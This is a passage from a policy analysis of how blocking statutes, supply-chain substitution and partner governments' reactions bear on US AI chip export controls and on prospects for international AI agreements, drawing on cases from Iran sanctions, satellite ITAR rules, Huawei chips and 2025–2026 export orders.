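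France, Germany and Britain also tried to help companies keep trading with Iran. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a payment channel designed to avoid moving money across Iran's border. A European firm that bought Iranian goods would pay a European firm that had sold medicine to Iran, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine would pay the Iranian seller of the goods. INSTEX completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023. They blamed Iran for obstructing it, but the channel needed European imports from Iran to balance the exports, and European refiners had stopped buying Iranian oil.

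### Which law companies obeyed

Companies with a lot to lose in the United States generally obeyed American law. SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries payment messages between banks, cut off Iranian banks in November 2018, three months after the EU ban took effect.

In the same month, the German phone company Telekom Deutschland ended all its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, which the Iranian state owns. It also dropped at least four other Iran-linked companies. Bank Melli had always paid on time and could not do business in Germany without phone and internet connections. The bank sued, and a Hamburg court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021).

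The judges strengthened the ban in two ways, according to the Court's press release, *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021). The ban applies even if no American official has given the company an order. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence at first sight suggests that it was obeying American law, it has to prove that it wasn't. This burden of proof matters because the evidence is usually in the company's own files.

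The Court also held that a national court may cancel the termination of a contract only if doing so would not cause the company disproportionate loss. A company therefore has a stronger excuse for obeying American law the more it depends on the American market, and about half of the Telekom group's turnover came from the United States. The judges added that Telekom's apparent failure to ask the Commission for a permit should count against it.

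The penalties show why companies made this choice. The maximum German fine for breaking the ban was €500,000. The Telekom group's turnover in 2018 was about €76 billion, so its American business was worth roughly €38 billion a year. If that business earned a profit of 5 per cent, or €1.9 billion, then

500,000 ÷ 1,900,000,000 ≈ 1 in 3,800.

A one-in-3,800 chance of losing a year's American profit would therefore outweigh the largest possible fine. A court order to keep serving the bank would add to the cost of obeying Washington, but probably not enough to change the result.

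Companies elsewhere in Europe did much the same. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021) counts 63 notifications of harm between August 2018 and March 2021, 35 concerning Cuba and 28 Iran. Eighteen were about banking, including blocked transfers and closed accounts. Another 15 were about business partners, including airlines, software providers and postal services, which had often broken contracts to leave. This count is probably far too low, because a company that had itself dropped its Iranian customers would have been reporting its own offence.

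In the European Commission's *Summary of Results of the Open Public Consultation* (2021), 43 of 86 respondents said that extraterritorial sanctions had a high or very high negative effect on them. Most thought that the statute had failed to protect European companies. Eight agreed that leaving penalties to member states was an efficient way to enforce it, and 45 disagreed. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a consultation, but the respondents' explanations fit the Telekom case. They cited little enforcement, slow permits, and a right to damages that is hard to use when a foreign government caused the loss. The Spanish hotel group Iberostar, which was facing a Helms-Burton lawsuit, had waited 528 days for guidance from Brussels, according to the headline of *European Commission (EC) Reports "Several" EU-Based "Persons and Companies"*.

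### Whether the EU would block chip controls

The annex to the EU blocking statute already lists one American rule that resembles the chip controls, the Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations. They restrict the re-export of American goods to Iran from third countries, with a de minimis threshold of 10 per cent. The Commission could add BIS's chip rules if it found that they applied extraterritorially and harmed EU interests. The European Parliament and the Council would then have two months to object, or six if either asked for more time.

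Suppose it did, and a data centre in Frankfurt had a Chinese tenant and enough chips to need a licence under the November 2026 rule. The statute would bar the operator from evicting the tenant to satisfy BIS, and probably from applying for the American licence. If the operator ignored BIS, it could lose its supply of Nvidia chips. The Commission can permit a company to comply with a blocked law, and one criterion is whether the company would otherwise lose essential inputs that it cannot reasonably replace. Nvidia's chips fit that description fairly well, so the Commission would have to let many operators obey the American rule it had blocked. No court or regulator has tested this reasoning, but it suggests that the statute would protect data centres even less than it protected trade with Iran.

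The EU's caution in a more serious dispute this autumn supports the same conclusion. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, having earlier sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors. The chairs of five European Parliament bodies called for the EU to use the blocking statute (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court*, 2026), and Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) did too. But the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating as Kallas Calls Blocking Statute*, 2026). On 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still would not say whether the Commission would use it (Anadolu Ajansı, *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*). One American exemption that lets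 firms deal with the court ends on 7 April 2027. Parliament and the Council would have two months to object, so the Commission would have to act by about 7 February to have the measure in place by then, unless they cleared it sooner.

Since December 2023, the EU has also had the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it answer economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. The pressure must be an attempt to change an EU or member state policy, and member states must agree by qualified majority that it amounts to coercion. An ordinary licence requirement for chips might not qualify. BIS's warning to countries that "tolerate evasion" comes closer to qualifying, because it threatens import restrictions unless governments change how they enforce the rules. The EU had not used the instrument by the end of 2025.

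Brazil passed a similar law in April 2025. Its Economic Reciprocity Law lets the government suspend trade concessions and intellectual property obligations in response to unilateral measures that interfere with Brazil's policy choices. Brazil could in principle apply it to BIS's new licence requirement.

A blocking statute is weak evidence that a government will refuse to cooperate. The EU had a statute against American sanctions in force throughout 2022, when it worked closely with Washington on sanctions against Russia. Such laws show that a government objects to extraterritorial measures in principle. An unused law is harder to interpret, because a government may choose not to use it out of either goodwill or fear of the consequences.

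### China's laws and its rare-earth controls

China's commerce ministry issued its own blocking rules in January 2021. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, they cover foreign measures that improperly restrict Chinese parties' trade with third countries. The rules ban compliance with a measure only after the ministry issues an order against it, whereas the EU's ban automatically covers every law listed in the annex. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. It lets the government act against people who help make or carry out foreign measures it considers discriminatory, by freezing their assets, refusing them entry and forbidding business with them. Chinese companies can also sue firms that help implement such measures.

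After five years without a formal blocking order, the ministry issued its first, against American measures, on 2 May 2026, according to the law firm Fangda Partners. By then the State Council, China's cabinet, had added two sets of regulations, Decree 834 on supply chain security and Decree 835 on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes these as systematising and selectively expanding the older tools. The new mechanisms include injunctions against enforcing foreign measures, a "malicious entity list" and a right to sue, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026).

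Decree 835 is broad. It covers foreign actions that violate international law and harm China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) counts export controls among the measures that the two decrees could be used to counter, and warns multinational companies of conflicting duties. A Malaysian data centre that evicted a Chinese tenant to satisfy BIS could therefore face penalties in China, but it is unclear whether Beijing would punish a small foreign operator.

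China has also adopted the method that these laws condemn. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A €50,000 machine with €60 of Chinese magnets would have needed a licence. The usual American threshold is 25 per cent, so US law would apply to the same machine only if it contained €12,500 of controlled parts, although the November chip rule has no minimum. Beijing also planned to review exports for advanced chips, or for AI with possible military uses, case by case.

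Beijing suspended these controls for a year after trade talks with Washington, before the rule on foreign-made goods had taken effect. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China still requires licences, as it has since April 2025, for seven other rare earths, some of them critical for high-performance magnets.

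This makes American conduct look less unusual to partner governments. If both powers claim authority over goods made in other countries, a government has less reason to single out Washington as untrustworthy, though it may become warier of signing anything with either. The short extension also leaves the threat in place, and a two-month pause is a weak assurance by Schelling's standard.

### Secrecy laws and the records inspectors need

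A law against foreign controls could obstruct a safety agreement even if every government trusted the others. Inspectors would need companies' records, and incident reports would contain technical details. Several laws restrict what companies may give to foreign authorities:

| Law | What it restricts | When disclosure is possible |
|---|---|---|
| French statute of 1968, widened in 1980 | Giving foreign authorities economic or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests; giving such information as evidence for foreign proceedings | Under a treaty or international agreement |
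| British act of 1980 | Giving commercial documents to a foreign court or authority, if a minister forbids it | Unless a minister intervenes |
| Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, 2021 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies | With the approval of Chinese authorities |

So much is on the books. How the laws would apply to AI inspections is inference, because no government has yet had to decide.

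A formal treaty would remove most of the French obstacle, since the statute is subject to international agreements. In China, Article 36 requires officials to handle foreign requests according to treaties or the principle of reciprocity, so they could approve disclosures that a treaty required. An international agency that only verified limits on AI would probably not count as a law enforcement body under Article 36, but BIS very likely would, because it investigates and punishes breaches of export law. A verification system could therefore fall under Article 36 if it passed its data to BIS. Chinese rules on state secrets and on exporting important data could apply whether or not it did.

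The laws may cause more trouble for informal cooperation. Governments might begin incident-sharing through a memorandum between their testing institutes instead of a treaty, and a memorandum might not qualify for the French exception. In that case, a French lab would need to check with its government before telling an American agency about a serious weakness in a model used by the French army.

The French statute has seldom stopped disclosure. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American judges could order French companies to produce evidence despite the statute. The best-known conviction, in 2007, led to a €10,000 fine for a lawyer. The statute does more to give the French government a say in which records leave the country than to keep them there.

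The origin of the French blocking statute is more relevant to chip controls. Legislators passed it after American investigators demanded shipping companies' papers, and it is still in force 58 years later. Extraterritorial demands can thus leave legal barriers that outlast the dispute and that later negotiators have to work around. Decrees 834 and 835 might create similar barriers for AI negotiators.

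An earlier dispute over company audits shows that governments can lift such barriers. For more than a decade, Beijing kept American inspectors from freely examining the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove these companies from American exchanges if the inspectors were shut out for three years in a row. The two countries' regulators signed an agreement in August 2022, and an American team inspected records in Hong Kong from September to November. The inspections continued after BIS imposed its first sweeping chip controls on China on 7 October, and in December the American audit regulator announced that it had received complete access.

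This counts against the idea that chip controls quickly spoil cooperation on everything else. It also fits the theory of assurance, because Congress had specified what would end the threat and an American regulator confirmed that China had done it. But Chinese companies stood to lose access to American investors, and audit papers are much less sensitive than the contents of an AI data centre. Five large state-owned companies had also announced in August that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which took some of the most sensitive businesses out of the inspection system. In an AI agreement, Beijing might similarly ask to exempt military and state laboratories from inspection.

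## Supply chains that move away from American technology

Blocking statutes order companies to ignore American controls. Companies can also avoid the controls by redesigning products or changing suppliers until US law no longer applies, which is known as de-Americanization. They then don't have to choose between two countries' laws. These changes might also outlast the controls, because a company that has paid for a new design has little reason to scrap it after the controls end.

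### Satellites under arms-export rules

The best-documented case is commercial satellites. In 1996 the United States moved them from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, to the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules. Around that time, the American manufacturers Hughes and Loral helped a Chinese launch company find out why two of its rockets had failed. Members of Congress feared that this advice had helped China's missile programme, and Congress put satellites back under ITAR from March 1999.

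Congress had China in mind, but the rules also affected customers in friendly countries. American manufacturers now needed approval to discuss a satellite's technical performance with its buyer or to insure it in London, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. In 2003 the operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual builder, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared delays in export approval. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium.

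The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) reports that the European and French space agencies paid part of the development costs. The main market was China, whose rockets could not launch satellites with American parts.

American companies described the effects of US export controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). One supplier said that customers in allied countries would "do everything possible to avoid" ITAR. Some foreign buyers paid more for products that US rules didn't cover. American companies also turned away business, often because they could not follow the rules. One refused to sell magnets to a Canadian firm that made satellite products, even though the firm said the parts were not controlled.

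Estimates of the lost sales vary widely. The highest comes from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, as reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*.

| Source | Period | Estimated loss | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | 1999 to about 2005 | $2.5–6.0 billion | $0.4–0.9 billion |
| Trade group, in SpacePolicyOnline | 1999–2009 | $20.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| BIS's first survey, 2007 | 2003–06 | $2.35 billion | $0.6 billion |
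| BIS's second survey, 2014 | 2009–12 | $1.0–2.0 billion | $0.25–0.5 billion |

Advocates of looser rules usually cited market share. The American share of world revenue from making satellites fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. A rough calculation suggests that the rules directly explain about a quarter of this. Makers of commercial satellites earned $10.2 billion in 2004, so a fall of 22 percentage points was worth about $2.24 billion a year. American companies told BIS that the rules lost them $588 million a year, and

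588 ÷ 2,244 ≈ 26 per cent.

The true figure could be lower, because the survey covered all space products and its respondents stood to benefit from looser rules. It could also be higher, because companies may not have known about foreign buyers who never approached them.

*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) gives several reasons to doubt that the rules caused most of the decline in the American share. The telecommunications industry crashed in 2001, just as that share was falling. Manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, at least three years after most orders, so sales in 1996–98 largely reflected satellites ordered under the earlier ITAR controls. The first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005, too late to explain most of the decline. At the time, the State Department also blamed competition and technical faults, according to the Los Angeles Times article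 *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

The lost American share also came back. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, had called it "permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). By 2013 it had reached 69 per cent, with ITAR still in force. By then Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellites, had dropped the ITAR-free line. US investigators found that the line's most profitable model had contained American parts all along.

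The Space Review reports that no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to US export rules between 1999 and 2006. According to the Office of Space Commerce, the US government published rules in May 2014 that returned many satellites to Commerce Department control, but a ban on sales to China remained for satellites with any American content.

Governments kept cooperating on space despite the dispute. In June 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed to make their satellite navigation systems, GPS and Galileo, compatible. *The First Barrier*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes how European companies were gradually designing American components out of satellites and rocket motors in the same decade. Companies' moves away from American technology are therefore weak evidence that their governments will refuse to sign agreements.

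### Company-level evidence

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, measured how supply chains change after BIS restricts a company. It compared each American supplier whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its export control lists with American companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to China, but not to listed customers. The comparison ran from three years before a listing to three years after.

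The suppliers pulled back further than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared future controls, or feared that unlisted customers would pass goods on to listed ones. American suppliers could similarly avoid customers in Malaysia and Brazil that pose little risk of diversion.

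Listings also hurt the American suppliers. Their share prices fell by an average of 2.5 per cent more than expected within 20 days, a loss of $857 million per company and about $130 billion across 156 companies. Revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and employment by 6.6 per cent. The suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries within three years.

The listed Chinese companies adapted more easily. They found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue also rose at non-American firms that already supplied them, especially those in countries allied with the United States. Chinese companies bought chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML for several years before the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted those sales.

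Allied countries can profit from American controls until Washington asks them to join in. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) modelled a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China. American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, while South Korean, EU, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would together gain $62 billion and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. The foreign direct product rule takes away part of the allied gain for the most advanced chips. This gives partner governments a commercial reason to resent the rule, which has little to do with whether they trust Washington to keep a treaty.

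The New York Fed study is a limited guide to AI. It matched only 92 of 732 listed Chinese entities to records of their suppliers, its data end in 2023, and it doesn't cover listed companies in other countries.

### China's refusal of the H200

The usual roles were reversed with Nvidia's H200 chip, when Washington relaxed a control and Beijing declined the goods. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to China. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, according to GDN Online, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

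Nusca's *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026) reports that Beijing told companies in early January to pause their orders for the chips. Officials then said they would approve purchases only in special cases such as university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Chinese authorities also told customs agents that the chips were not permitted, but gave no reason and did not say whether the ban was permanent, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

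Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September. By then Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in total (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. Beijing therefore turned down computing power equal to about 85 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

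Beijing may have banned the chips to force Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones, as Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in the opinion article *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). The timing offers some support, because China also banned a set of foreign cybersecurity products that month, according to MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026). Beijing may also have expected Washington to change its mind again, or suspected hidden functions in the chips. Any of these motives would produce the same ban, so the ban alone does not show how much Beijing distrusts American promises. It does suggest that Beijing sees little value in a concession that gives access to an older chip without any commitment about future sales.

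### How far Chinese chips have replaced American ones

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Moving the work of answering users' requests to new hardware is easier than moving the training of a frontier model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* questions the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

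Huawei's chip supply is also small and still depends partly on foreign components. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Like the ITAR-free satellite, these chips were marketed as more independent than they were.

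*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The paper uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips are inside. This comparison covers only two sites. Nationally, China has received about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and the United States 72 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

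Partner governments cannot easily turn to Huawei, which has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A Malaysian data centre that wants to avoid American rules has almost no one else to buy from in quantity.

### Chinese open-weight models

Switching models is much easier than switching chips. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines. Users don't need a promise of continued access, because no government can withdraw a copy already on a server in Singapore or Brazil.

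Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a platform through which developers send requests to many companies' models. The two figures may not be comparable, since the first covers all traffic and the second only the top models.

OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the world's AI use. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, companies with their own contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone running a downloaded model privately. The last group means that it misses some use of Chinese models as well. And it counts tokens, the pieces of text that models process, rather than spending. Suppose Chinese models have 61 per cent of the tokens at $0.30 per million and the others have 39 per cent at $5 (both prices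 are invented). The Chinese share of spending is then

(61 × 0.30) ÷ (61 × 0.30 + 39 × 5) ≈ 9 per cent.

Actual revenue supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Graylin and Rosenwasser link the shift to the order of 12 June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models take longer than that to train, so the order may explain the advertising but not the models. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already built national models on Qwen in 2025, perhaps because it was good and free. A government that runs Qwen on Nvidia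 chips also still depends on American hardware.

### What Europe has spent on its own computing

European institutions have announced far more funding than they have demonstrably spent. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Private investors had pledged €150 billion of this, so the total is a target rather than a budget. In January 2026 EU governments amended the rules of their joint supercomputing body to let it support gigafactories.

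The Commission's own purchase of cloud services is smaller but more concrete. In October 2025 it opened a tender that scored bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law. The tender is worth up to €180 million over six years, or about €30 million a year, which is also a ceiling on future spending.

JUPITER, a German supercomputer that opened in September 2025, cost about €500 million and runs on roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips. It reduces Europe's dependence on American cloud companies but not on American chips. Amazon opened a "European Sovereign Cloud" in Germany in January 2026 and plans to invest €7.8 billion there by 2040. European staff run it, but its parent company is still subject to American law.

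None of this spending can be attributed to chip controls alone. European politicians who call for digital sovereignty also worry about privacy, tariffs and American sanctions.

### How much would have happened without controls

China and Europe both had industrial policies before the October 2022 controls. China set up a national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates China's domestic chip effort to years before the AI boom. The EU founded its joint supercomputing body in 2018. Hoffner argues that Europe and China similarly had military and economic reasons to build their own satellites, regardless of US policy.

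Even so, controls seem to speed up substitution. Crosignani and colleagues compared Chinese companies that BIS had listed with unlisted ones under the same national industrial policy. The listed companies turned to Chinese suppliers more, and the two groups had not been diverging beforehand. BIS may have chosen companies that Beijing was about to favour anyway, but the lack of an earlier trend makes this less likely.

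The orders for two million H200s also show that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips after three years of controls, and would have kept buying them if left alone. China would probably have built an AI chip industry without American controls, but its companies would have bought less from it, and later. It is harder to say how much of Beijing's present insistence on Chinese chips comes from the controls, because Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency and can use the controls to justify the policy.

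Prices could help distinguish distrust from ordinary competition. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. A foreign buyer who was free to buy either chip and chose Huawei's would be giving up a lot of computing per dollar to avoid American law. Some satellite buyers paid a premium for that reason. AI chip buyers outside China have had little chance to do the same, because Huawei has so few chips to sell them.

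### What a split supply chain means for agreements

American leverage over China is weaker than the gap in computing power implies, because Beijing has shown that it will go without American chips even though it could use them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce in any one year until at least 2028. American leverage remains strong over partner governments, which have no domestic equivalent of Huawei.

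Verification would suffer more directly. An inspector who counts Nvidia chips in a data centre can compare the total with records at Nvidia, TSMC and the companies that build servers. For Huawei's newer chips, most of those records are at Huawei and its Chinese manufacturers, so a false count would be easier to hide. Without such records, Cottier and Bye found the Inner Mongolia site, identified the buildings that hold AI chips and saw which ones were running. But their 90 per cent confidence interval for its computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If a treaty capped each site at 100,000, they could not have told whether this one complied.

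Smuggling makes records of chips less reliable. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Sellers have disguised where these chips went, and a Chinese company that showed them to inspectors could expose its suppliers to American prosecution. An agreement might have to include an amnesty for past smuggling before anyone would declare the chips.

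Testers in any country can download an open-weight model and examine it without the developer's permission, which makes shared testing easier. But if they find a dangerous ability, the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

A government with its own supply of chips also has less to fear from a deal. In the trust game with controls that end on signature, an honest agreement is worth 4 to the government, and cheating while the United States keeps its word is worth 3. Mutual refusal is worth 1 and betrayal by the United States 0, so the government needs to be 50 per cent sure of American good faith. Suppose domestic chips raise the value of refusal to 1.5 but leave the values of an honest agreement and of cheating unchanged. If betrayal is worth *b* and the chance of American good faith is *p*, the government joins when

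4*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*).

The trust it needs then depends on *b*:

- If betrayal is still worth 0, the trust needed rises to 60 per cent.
- If domestic chips also raise the value of being betrayed to 0.5, it stays at 50 per cent.
- If they raise that value to 1, it falls to 33 per cent.

A domestic chip supply therefore makes an agreement easier when it protects a government from betrayal more than it improves the government's position without a deal. That is plausible for verification if the government's main fear is that Washington will use inspection data to cut off its chips after it has limited its own AI development. It is less plausible for incident-sharing, because domestic chips do not stop a rival from exploiting a weakness that the government has reported. Euratom's history fits the verification case, because Euratom gave Washington a right of consent over reprocessing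 only after Western Europe had built its own uranium enrichment capacity.

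## What partner governments said about the controls of 2025 and 2026

Few partner governments can replace American chips soon, so they usually respond to a new control first with a public statement. Partner governments made such statements about three American measures: the diffusion rule of January 2025, an order in June 2026 against two AI models, and the licence requirement that BIS placed on five countries in November 2026. The strength of the reactions did not match the immediate harm. Polish ministers protested against a cap ten times larger than their country's stock of chips, while Malaysia, which had far more data-centre investment at stake, told its operators to comply.

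### The diffusion rule of January 2025

BIS published the diffusion rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, describe its three groups of countries:

- Eighteen close allies, ten of them in the EU, could import advanced chips without limit.
- Most other countries could each import about 50,000 chips of the H100's class between 2025 and 2027, or about 100,000 if they signed a technology security agreement with Washington.
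- About 20 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, could import none.

The middle group included 17 of the EU's 27 members, among them Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and every country that had joined since 2004. Purchases of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards a country's cap. A company in the middle group could apply for a certificate to buy about 320,000 chips outside the cap. Companies from the favoured countries could put no more than 25 per cent of their computing capacity in the middle group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the group.

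The rule also covered some models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, if a model was trained on the very largest clusters, companies could not store its weights in arms-embargoed countries and could export them only to organisations headquartered in the favoured group, under strict security standards.

Poland is one of the largest buyers of American arms, and its leaders had expected better. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) translates what they said in the first weeks of 2025:

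- President Andrzej Duda said Poland had landed in "the second basket of countries", outside the group that Washington trusted most, and expected this to do Poland harm.
- Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski called the decision incomprehensible, wanted equal treatment for all EU countries and asked the foreign minister to take urgent action.
- The digital ministry complained that nobody had consulted Poland "at any stage".
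- Krzysztof Paszyk, the minister for development and technology, said that European allies could easily become "collateral damage" in the effort to contain China.
- Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital minister, pointed out that a new administration might "arrange the world completely differently", which made it hard to plan public purchases several years ahead.

Most of these complaints were about how much Washington trusted Poland, but a treaty depends on how much Poland trusts Washington. The two can be connected. CoCom's members, for example, took American re-export rules as a sign of distrust and began to resent the whole system. But a president who feels slighted may still expect the United States to honour what it signs, and only Standerski spoke directly about whether an American policy would last.

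The practical loss was small at first, because Poland would have taken years to reach the cap. Wójtowicz and Zaręba estimated that the country had about 5,000 advanced chips, mostly in universities and research centres, and the cap allowed it to buy ten times as many. They thought 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model but too few for private companies to build leading ones, so the cap still limited Polish ambitions.

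Within days, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's interest. The controls also divided the single market, since a company in Berlin could buy without limit and one in Warsaw could not. According to Wójtowicz and Zaręba, several of the newer member states criticised this division. They mention no protest from Greece, Luxembourg or Portugal, which faced the same cap, although they were writing only two days after the announcement. The newer members may have minded the ranking more because many of them rely on the United States for protection against Russia.

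India and Israel also complained about being excluded from the favoured group, according to the Carnegie Endowment. India's grievance was more practical than Poland's, because a country of its size was likely to reach the cap quickly. Switzerland was also in the middle group. Wójtowicz and Zaręba found it hard to reconcile its exclusion, or Israel's, with the official criteria, which were strong export controls and policies in line with American interests.

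These governments could double their chip caps by signing an agreement, but none could see a way to move from the middle group to the favoured one. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the rule did not mention this possibility. The rule's designers had meant chips to be an incentive, yet they offered no assurance about moving up, which was what Duda cared about most.

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, most of which was due to take effect two days later. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". On the last point, BIS accepted Poland's complaint almost word for word. This admission is weaker evidence than it looks, because a new administration had reason to find fault with its predecessor's rule, and Nvidia and other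 American companies had also lobbied against it. BIS finally repealed the rule in November 2026, in the same document that put five partner countries on a new list.

### The order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone to be sure of complying.

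Two features of American export law help explain how this could happen so fast. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product or group of customers, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. The law can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. So a French engineer in San Francisco can need a licence to see technology that an American colleague can see without one. Online providers seldom know their customers' nationalities, so a ban on all foreigners is hard to obey without shutting the service down.

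The order applied to models, not chips, so it was not a compute control. It is still relevant to how partners judge the chip controls, because the same department issued both under the same body of law. In one respect it went further than the chip controls did at the time, because it stopped foreigners from using models that stayed on Anthropic's machines. BIS extended its chip controls to rented computing five months later.

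The US government gave no reason at the time. Anthropic believed officials thought they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5 (bypass its safeguards).

*Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 16 June France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said the government would adopt an AI model based on technology from the French company Mistral. He argued that recent days had shown the danger of relying only on partners' goodwill. The next day, at the G7 summit in Évian, President Emmanuel Macron said the order was a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but called its limits a "bad thing". He described the American reaction as "in some regards strictly nationalist".

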